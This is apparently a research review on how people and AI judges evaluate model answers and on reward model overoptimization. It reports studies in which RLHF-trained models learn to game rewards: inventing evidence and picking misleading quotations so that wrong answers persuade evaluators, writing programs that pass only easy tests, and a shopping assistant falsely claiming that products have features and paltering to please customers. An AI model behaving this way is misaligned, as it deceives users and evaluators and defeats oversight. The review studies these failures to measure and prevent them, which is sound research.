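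Confidence is useful to a judge only if it varies with correctness. The probability a language model assigns to an answer partly predicts whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of that information reaches readers. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

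The researchers then varied the wording so that explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is A" or "I am somewhat sure the answer is A", according to their university (UC Irvine, 2025). When the phrase matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, participants estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had not been taught to weigh confidence differently, but the wording they were already inclined to use as a cue had become a valid one.

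The overestimates may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly. Participants who expected the higher accuracy they were used to would have guessed too high. This objection applies less to the result on wording, which also concerns how well people distinguished one answer from another.

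Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found a less regular effect of length with a more recent model. They had 24 people judge 15 GPT-5 responses to questions from a critical-thinking test. In seven responses, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the two didn't fit. The table shows their estimates of how often participants accepted the responses.

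| Length of response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

Participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones when responses were short. They did much better with medium-length responses and lost most of that advantage with long ones. The margins of error are wide, and with only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, one or two unusually hard questions could have produced the pattern. If the pattern is real, a regression that gives length a single weight, as most lens model studies do, would miss it.

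Training may also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. They ran no new experiments and base this claim on OpenAI's report on GPT-4. They also checked the documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. The claim is plausible for current models, but developers have published little that would confirm it.

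Poor calibration does not necessarily make confidence a less valid cue. If training made a model ten points more confident in every answer, its confidence would still rank the answers in the same order and correlate equally well with correctness. A judge who took the numbers at face value would accept more wrong answers, but one who compared answers with each other would do as well as before. Validity falls when the confidence of wrong answers rises towards that of right ones. Rewarding assertiveness could have this effect, because uncertain answers have the most room to become more assertive. The change would appear in the wording that raters see, which can be well calibrated when the model's internal probabilities are not, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore want any evaluation of calibration to state which kind of confidence it tests.

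### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. Laubrock applied the full lens model equation to such judges. The equation requires a task with a known truth, so the models had to decide whether a short German chat message came from a student or from an AI. This differs from judging whether an answer is correct, but it allows a clean comparison between the available cues and the cues the judge uses. The study covered six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

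Valid cues were available. Laubrock measured accuracy as d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when a judge ranks human and AI texts the wrong way round. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. Probes, which are classifiers trained on the language models' internal states, reached between 0.95 and 1.80, so the models also represented the relevant information, but their answers were much less accurate. The table shows d′ before and after post-training, and the matching index G from the lens model equation. G is from the final models, except for Apertus and OLMo 2, where it is from the stage after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

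| Model | d′ before | d′ after | G after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | +0.28 | +0.37 |

Laubrock calculated G from 34 properties of the text. The post-trained models tended to treat long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI writing. In these messages, however, the students used more adjectives and long words, while the AI wrote in a more varied, verb-heavy style. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of stiff, formal AI prose, but did not test this. Qwen3 already had a G of −0.53 before post-training, so post-training did not create its misreading.

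A strongly negative G means that the judge uses informative cues in the wrong direction. When Laubrock tested the regressions on held-out messages, environmental predictability was 0.40. Gemma 3 12B's cue weights, applied with perfect consistency, would therefore correlate with the truth at −0.58 × 0.40, or −0.23. Reversing every verdict would change this to +0.23, but reversal would not help a judge whose cues are uninformative.

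These results do not show that training on preferences causes the misreading, because in most cases the decline was complete before any preference training began. OLMo 2 and Apertus have released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On summaries of textbook chapters, d′ fell during supervised fine-tuning, from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2, and it barely changed in the later stages, including those that used preferences. One version of OLMo 3 was an exception, getting worse on the chat messages only at the preference stage.

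Post-training could also improve a model's judgments. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could recover the truth of these statements almost perfectly from every model, before and after post-training. But the Apertus base model tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones (d′ = −0.88), and OLMo 2 used the information only weakly (0.80). After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus reached the highest measurable score, 4.54, and OLMo 2 reached 3.36. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements well.

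The fine-tuning data offer a possible explanation. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of whether news texts were human or AI. On newspaper articles from a different source, d′ rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On the chat messages it fell to −0.58, compared with −0.21. The correct labels had taught the model real differences between human and AI news, but some of them led it to the wrong answer in chats.

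A further test used hotel reviews, half written by guests and half by people paid to invent a stay. After post-training, the models that Laubrock analyzed with the lens model all treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although this cue had a correlation of only 0.03 with the truth. They ignored first-person pronouns, the strongest single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33. The models' assumption has some basis, since detail did help to separate honest people from liars in Hartwig and Bond's synthesis. But it failed in these written reviews, even though people, not machines, had invented the false ones.

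Larger models may do better at ranking texts. In a pilot with the same chat messages, four commercial models labeled at most 16 percent of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of them, recognized at most 14 percent of its own. But its confidence ratings ranked human and AI messages correctly more often than not, so its main problem was where it set the threshold for calling a message AI. Someone who saw only its yes-or-no verdicts would conclude that it couldn't tell the two apart.

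### Failures of validity and of utilization

Sorting these failures requires evidence about the truth as well as the verdict. The table includes cases with and without that evidence.

| Judge | Cue | Effect on the verdict | Relation to the truth | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM participants | Length | Strongly positive | Not measured | Unknown |
| Reward models | Jargon, vagueness | Positive, unlike in people | Not measured | Utilization, if people's preferences are the standard |
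| Crowdworkers | Cautious tone | More errors reported | Fewer errors | Utilization |
| Readers of usual explanations | Expressed confidence | Strong when it varies | Weak until the wording was matched | Validity |
| Readers of usual explanations | Length | Positive | None | Utilization |
| Readers of GPT-5 responses | Mismatch between reasoning and conclusion | Often overlooked | Reveals the error | Utilization |
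| Post-trained language models | Style of chat messages | Often reversed | Moderate | Utilization |

Most failures in these studies are failures of utilization. Hartwig and Bond found the opposite for lies, where people chose roughly the right cues but the cues were weak. The difference is partly due to the choice of tasks. To show that a judge misuses a valid cue, researchers need material that contains one, so they plant an error or pick texts that a simple classifier can separate. Raters of difficult answers may often face material that offers no valid cue they can use in the time they have, and their failures would then be mostly of validity.

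Better weights can correct most of the utilization failures in the table, but improving the raters' weights may not improve the reward model's. Teaching raters to distrust jargon would do little if they already dislike it and the reward model rewards it because it accompanies substance in the training data. In that case, developers would have to change the comparisons or give the reward model a better way to measure substance.

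## How much optimization can approval bear before accuracy falls?

A reward model that gives length or jargon too much weight can still improve a policy's answers for a while, as long as better answers also score higher on average. To find out how long the improvement lasts, researchers need a second, more trusted score that isn't used in training. This line of research began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model to provide that score instead of expensive human judgments.

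### A reward model as the gold judge

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold judge. They compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always labeling the answer that the gold judge scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimized policies against these smaller models. They scored the resulting answers with the gold judge but did not use those scores in the optimization.

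They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The method can only return answers the model could already give, but with a larger n it finds rarer ones. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of all possible answers that score below a given one. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has the density n·u^(n − 1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives the formula. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the formula is in general an upper bound. The true divergence is lower if the model often repeats answers. The formula gives a KL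 divergence of 0.64 for choosing from 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000, and 10 for 60,000.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small reward model picked as n grew.

| Answers to choose from | Answer picked | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
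| 30 | Something for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model's score never falls, but the correct answer is selected only in the second row. The gold score jumps around on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts rises smoothly to a peak and then declines.

### Where the curves peak

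Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the average gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting model is

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement diminishes. If β were zero, both curves would rise linearly with √KL, as truth does when cues and truth are jointly normal. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

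Setting each slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so

peak at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, α − β − β·log d = 0, so

peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d

The paper plots its coefficients without listing their values, so this example uses the round numbers α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. At that point it is 0.6 standard deviations of the gold score. It falls to 0.57 with 1,000 answers, to 0.40 with 60,000, and to zero with 24 million.

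The shape of each curve around its peak doesn't depend on the coefficients. The table shows how much of the maximum gain remains if optimization stops too early or too late.

| d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
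| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | Worse than at the start | 0% |

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By these formulas, training for half the ideal time loses 15 percent of the possible gain, training for twice the ideal time loses 39 percent, and training for 2.7 times the ideal time loses all of it.

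### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization and reached higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β shrank as the models grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small reduction in β has a large effect. If α is 0.6, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 to one of 55 and raises the gain from 0.8 to 1.5.

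More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

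The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, since developers add the penalty to prevent this kind of decline. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's size. The penalty therefore improved quality no more than stopping earlier would have. It raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence, which made the policy look better without improving it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

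A KL divergence that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward instead, the two looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If every round behaved like the first and the distances simply added up, k rounds would increase the gold score at a given d by β·d·log k. Each round could then add as much as the first round's maximum gain, so four rounds would quadruple that maximum. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect the formula to break down when the rounds are very short. Fresh comparisons also don't reduce the part of the shortfall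 that comes from ordinary noise.

The peak also appears in methods that have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with direct preference optimization and two similar methods. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human one. Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted it well. With a loose limit on KL divergence, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model declined less than the smallest, and hardly at all with one of the methods.

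These methods can go wrong because comparisons constrain only the answers that raters saw. Suppose raters split evenly between answers A and B, and nobody rated answer C. A policy that gives A and B half the time each fits those comparisons perfectly, but so does a policy that almost always gives C, as long as it gives A and B equally often.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

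Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. A developer with M comparisons and a KL budget of K can then gain at most

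σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Two ceilings limit the gain from optimization, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. Even with a perfect judge, a policy that moves by K can gain at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N independent normal values exceeds their average by at most σ√(2·log N). Aouad and colleagues also prove that, when both budgets are large, well-chosen comparisons can get within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

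This suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks optimizing the reward model's mistakes. If p is 1 percent, 100,000 comparisons give a budget of 6.9 and a data ceiling of 3.9σ, and a million give a budget of 9.2 and a ceiling of 4.5σ. In best-of-n terms, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from ten times as many answers, but they raise the ceiling by only 14 percent.

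No one knows the value of p for a real system, because p only loosely represents how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about another. Developers can therefore use the rule to decide how the budget should grow with the data, but not to choose its starting value. The ceiling also doesn't show whether a policy that exceeds the budget stops improving or gets worse.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the n at which best-of-n sampling reached its highest gold score. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for M itself. But log M alone explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the two larger reward models, the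 square root fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise.

These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the recommended budget. The experiments compared best-of-n sampling with a reweighting of answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, without using human preferences or training any policies.

### When the comparisons are wrong

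Real comparisons contain mistakes. Aouad and colleagues also tested a gold judge with random errors in its labels, which were more likely for closer pairs. A third of the labels changed, but the peaks still followed roughly the same curve. To study heavier label errors, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 human comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result.

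Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points when Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels, 2.5 points at 20 percent and 4.5 points at 30 percent. The average score lead of preferred answers over rejected ones shrank much faster, halving at about 16 percent of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger.

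The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the two measures diverge. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70 percent of the time, A's score is 0.85 points higher. Randomly swapping a fifth of the labels reduces A's win rate to 62 percent and its lead to 0.49 points. A still scores higher, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change. Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10 percent corruption but less so at 30, where it fell by 4.5 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the uncorrupted model's margin over chance, which was only about 17 points.

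A smaller score gap between answers does no harm to best-of-n sampling if their ranking stays the same. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as halving the optimization pressure. But corruption damaged the ranking too. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick one answer per prompt, and computed gold scores for the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The uncorrupted reward model improved the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50 percent corruption it was effectively zero.

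At 50 percent every label is random, so selection could hardly have done better than chance. Yet this reward model's own score kept rising as n increased. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 4. If scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's average score is 1.0 with 4 answers, 1.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 64. The model's scores weren't entirely arbitrary, though, since it tended to rank longer answers higher.

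The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest leads, the reward model reversed 40 percent of its preferences, compared with 23 percent when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. Aouad and colleagues found robustness under a different kind of noise, which left the better answer more likely to win even in the closest pairs, so additional comparisons could average it out. Wu reversed every close pair, so more comparisons of that kind would reinforce the error.

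Wu also found signs that many preferences are weakly held. After 50 people had chosen between pairs of answers, Wu sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if it were their choice. They objected only 9 percent of the time and otherwise justified it. This suggests that some of their original choices could easily have been different, though it doesn't prove that those choices were wrong.

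### Choosing where to stop

A developer who watches only the reward cannot locate the peak, because average reward rises both before and after it. The reward curve does not bend at the peak either. Gao and colleagues found that reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to √KL, even while the gold score is falling. There may also be no peak, because quality can improve steadily or fall from the start, as Wahi points out.

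High accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not reliably predict output quality either. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between their models' accuracy on held-out comparisons and the quality of their summaries. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that in creative writing, judges with higher test accuracy often produced worse policies when used for training.

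A second reward model gives better information. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against only one. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This method detects mistakes peculiar to one reward model but misses those that both halves of the data share, such as favoring invented statistics.

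The gold judges in these experiments are also models of approval, so they have the same limitation. In the riddle, the gold judge scored the pothole higher than the sponge. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao distinguished three gaps: between the answers a reward model learned from and the new ones it scores, between the reward model and its data, and between the data and what people want. The experiment measured only the first two, and Gao thinks the third may account for most of the difficulty. The peaks therefore show when a policy's score from a better judge of the same kind stops rising. Accuracy may peak earlier, or never rise on questions where raters prefer the wrong answer.

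To find the peak in accuracy, developers have to check answers for correctness at several points during training. Distinguishing a small drop, such as from 80 to 77 percent, from chance takes about 1,500 checked answers at each of the two points, if the points use different prompts.

Extrapolating from a few early checks takes less work but is imprecise. In the best-of-n example above, exact measurements at n = 4 and n = 16 would determine both coefficients and put the peak at 147 answers. If the second measurement were 0.03 too high, the estimated peak would be about 2,100. Using that estimate would only reduce the gain from 0.60 to 0.55, but reinforcement learning can move much further past its peak. Developers can limit the damage by saving the policy at regular intervals and returning to an earlier version if a later check finds that accuracy has fallen.

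## Do approval-trained models learn to mislead people?

Gold judges can show that a policy has begun to exploit a reward model, but not whether its answers would also fool people. Some clearly wouldn't. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a reward model scores them highly, and any reader would reject such an answer immediately. Wording that makes a wrong answer more convincing is a more serious problem, because it persuades the people who would have to notice the error. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended, since no developer asks for it. The model needn't intend it either, as long as what earns reward in training also persuades human readers.

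### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues took questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and kept two of the four options for each, the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. They took the programming problems from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises, and the model had to write a Python program for each.

The starting models were small. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on 2,148 reference programs. They then trained both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using three different rewards:

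- **Task-specific reward for reading.** A reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people's verdicts on answers and arguments. Another research team had collected these verdicts, and had told its evaluators to do their best without a time limit.
- **General reward for reading.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers.
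- **Reward for programs.** A program earned reward if it passed the two easiest tests in its suite, the rule that imitated how evaluators check code.

The researchers hired 45 people to judge the reading answers and dropped ten after a practice round, mostly for poor accuracy or for always agreeing with the model's arguments. They kept 10 of 20 students to judge the programs. The reading evaluators could see the passage, and the programming evaluators could run the program on their own inputs. For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after RLHF. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

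Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The table also gives the evaluators' error rate and false positive rate. The error rate counts both the wrong answers they accepted and the right answers they did not accept. The false positive rate is measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
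|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than chance. Because about half of the reading answers were right, achievement, the correlation between verdict and truth, is roughly 1 minus twice the error rate. By that estimate, the task-specific reward lowered the evaluators' achievement from 0.14 to −0.17, and the general reward lowered it from 0.18 to 0.04. The evaluators were already poor at this task in three minutes, and training the model removed the little ability they had.

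The first row also implies that evaluators accepted fewer right answers than before. If half of the answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers should raise overall approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain these results. The evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking those answers. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

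As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments stayed unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Wrong answers became persuasive because the imperfect rewards favored signs of correctness, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

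### How wrong answers became convincing

Evaluators' explanations of their verdicts show which cues changed. The model invented evidence for its reading answers both before and after RLHF. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and in one case an evaluator noticed that some of it supported the other option. After training, the evidence seemed to fit. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that appeared to favor the wrong option, which can mislead even an evaluator who looks them up. Its arguments were more consistent and its errors harder to see. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, and people easily caught the errors in its causal reasoning.

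Evaluators of programs usually looked first for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of these. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic wrote three to five tests instead. The wrong programs often passed them all, even though evaluators' tests were not used in training. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full test suite. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it failed the first test its evaluator wrote, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

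Before training, evaluators were right to treat inconsistent arguments, irrelevant evidence and crash-prone lines as signs of a wrong answer, because they mostly appeared in wrong answers. Training removed these signs from wrong answers without making the answers right, so evaluators who judged the same way became less accurate.

### The missing story

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, with support from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, originally wanted to extend the experiment. When they studied its code, they found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists these inputs but does not discuss what omitting the story means.

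The policy didn't get much of the story either, because the code cut each one off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Fluri and his colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6 percent of them in the training set and 86.4 percent in the validation set no longer contained enough to settle the question.

In a training rerun with the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. The trained policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, and even the published starting model had answered B in 88.5 percent of cases. A policy that can't identify the right option loses nothing by always choosing the same one and improving its argument for it.

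They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and gave the reward model new instructions that included marks showing which quotations appeared in the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as reward increased.

To find out which change mattered, Fluri and his colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to cutting the stories short for the policy and withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain must have come from the stories. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the decline. They did not test the two separately.

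They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, which is true if reward hacking means rising reward with falling accuracy, as they define it. But reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which is similar to what Wen and colleagues reported, where approval increased with little change in correctness. Because this run had no human evaluators, we can't tell whether its arguments had also become more persuasive.

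Fluri and his colleagues acknowledge other limits to their challenge. They corrected only the version with the general reward, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they did not repeat the human study. They also examined the programming task, but without retraining the model. The code for that task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect on programs. The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence, although its reward was a rule the original researchers wrote themselves, not a model of human preferences.

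Wen and his co-authors replied that they had limited the information on purpose. Real judges don't have time to check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates them. The judges in the earlier study that supplied the task-specific verdicts hadn't seen the full stories either, although they had help from debates and quote checking. Wen's team added that many companies without the largest computing budgets also shorten inputs during training. The team stressed that it had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception, and accepted that people might disagree about where unintended behavior begins.

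### Missing cues and neglected cues

The lens model helps show what each side gets right. In the reading task, the most valid cue is whether the argument fits the story, and the reward model had no access to that cue. Apart from a slight hint that the question and options may give, environmental predictability (Re) for this judge was close to zero, so no choice of weights could have made it accurate. By the covariance condition, training on a reward unrelated to correctness can't raise accuracy, but it can still raise reward by favoring whatever makes an argument sound good.

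The human evaluators, by contrast, had the story on their screens, so the valid cue was available to them but took time to use. Their verdicts on the starting model's answers correlated weakly but positively with the truth, so they were getting some information from the story or from flaws in the argument that the reward model may have missed. The paper's defense is therefore partly right, since a hurried judge resembles a judge without the story but is in a slightly better position.

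The defense also doesn't extend to the policy, because a judge's lack of time doesn't justify keeping the text from the model that writes the answer. A policy that sees only a tenth of the story is most like a model facing a question beyond its knowledge. That situation is common in practice, but a developer training a model to answer reading questions would be unlikely to give it so little of the text.

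The original experiment thus tested training when the policy lacked the facts it needed and the reward model couldn't detect this. Under those conditions, training could improve only approval, and it did. In the corrected version, the policy had the facts and the reward model could check them, and approval and accuracy rose together, as those who think judges can check answers would predict. The two results are compatible because they concern different environments, and a real collection of prompts contains some of each.

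One part of the original finding survives the challenge. The policy had no contact with the evaluators during training. It learned from reward models or from two simple tests, but what it learned still worked on people who had the story or could run the program. Persuasive wording learned from a crude imitation of a judge can therefore also work on a better-informed human judge.

The corrected version also doesn't show how convincing the remaining wrong answers are. If, pessimistically, they became as convincing as in the original experiment, people would accept 70 percent of them, up from 47 percent before training. With 28 percent of answers wrong, people would then accept a wrong answer in about 20 percent of all cases, compared with 24 percent before training, when 51 percent of answers were wrong. Users would be slightly better off overall, but they would be more likely to accept any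 given wrong answer.

### When the model has the facts and the user doesn't

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that had information the person lacked. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. They had the models act as a shopping assistant. A customer sees three products and their prices, and asks which of them has a certain feature. Only the assistant can see the list of each product's features.

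The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 such scenarios, for a total of 3,600. In one version the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, in another it showed that the product lacked it, and in the third it didn't mention the feature for that product. They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A second language model classified what the assistant claimed in each reply. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

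| What the assistant's list contained | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The untrained assistant correctly picked one for $302. The trained assistant recommended a $268 model, although the list did not specify its filter type. It described this model as a popular choice that "may meet your requirement" and mentioned the $302 model only as a more expensive alternative.

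The table shows how reliable the assistant's "yes" is for a customer. If the three situations are equally common, 73 percent of the products the model endorsed before RLHF had the feature. After RLHF, the figure was 39 percent, hardly better than the 33 percent expected from choosing a product at random. Customers had no way to check the claim, and good news about the cheapest product pleased them most. A false "yes" therefore probably earned more reward than an honest "no", which would make the covariance between truth and reward negative. The model's claims became less truthful here, whereas in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the reward was merely uninformative about truth and accuracy stayed about the same.

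More than 80 percent of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. The replies also contained more paltering (true statements that create a false impression) and more unverified claims. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each behavior harmed customers who then made a purchase decision. The harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale of customer benefit.

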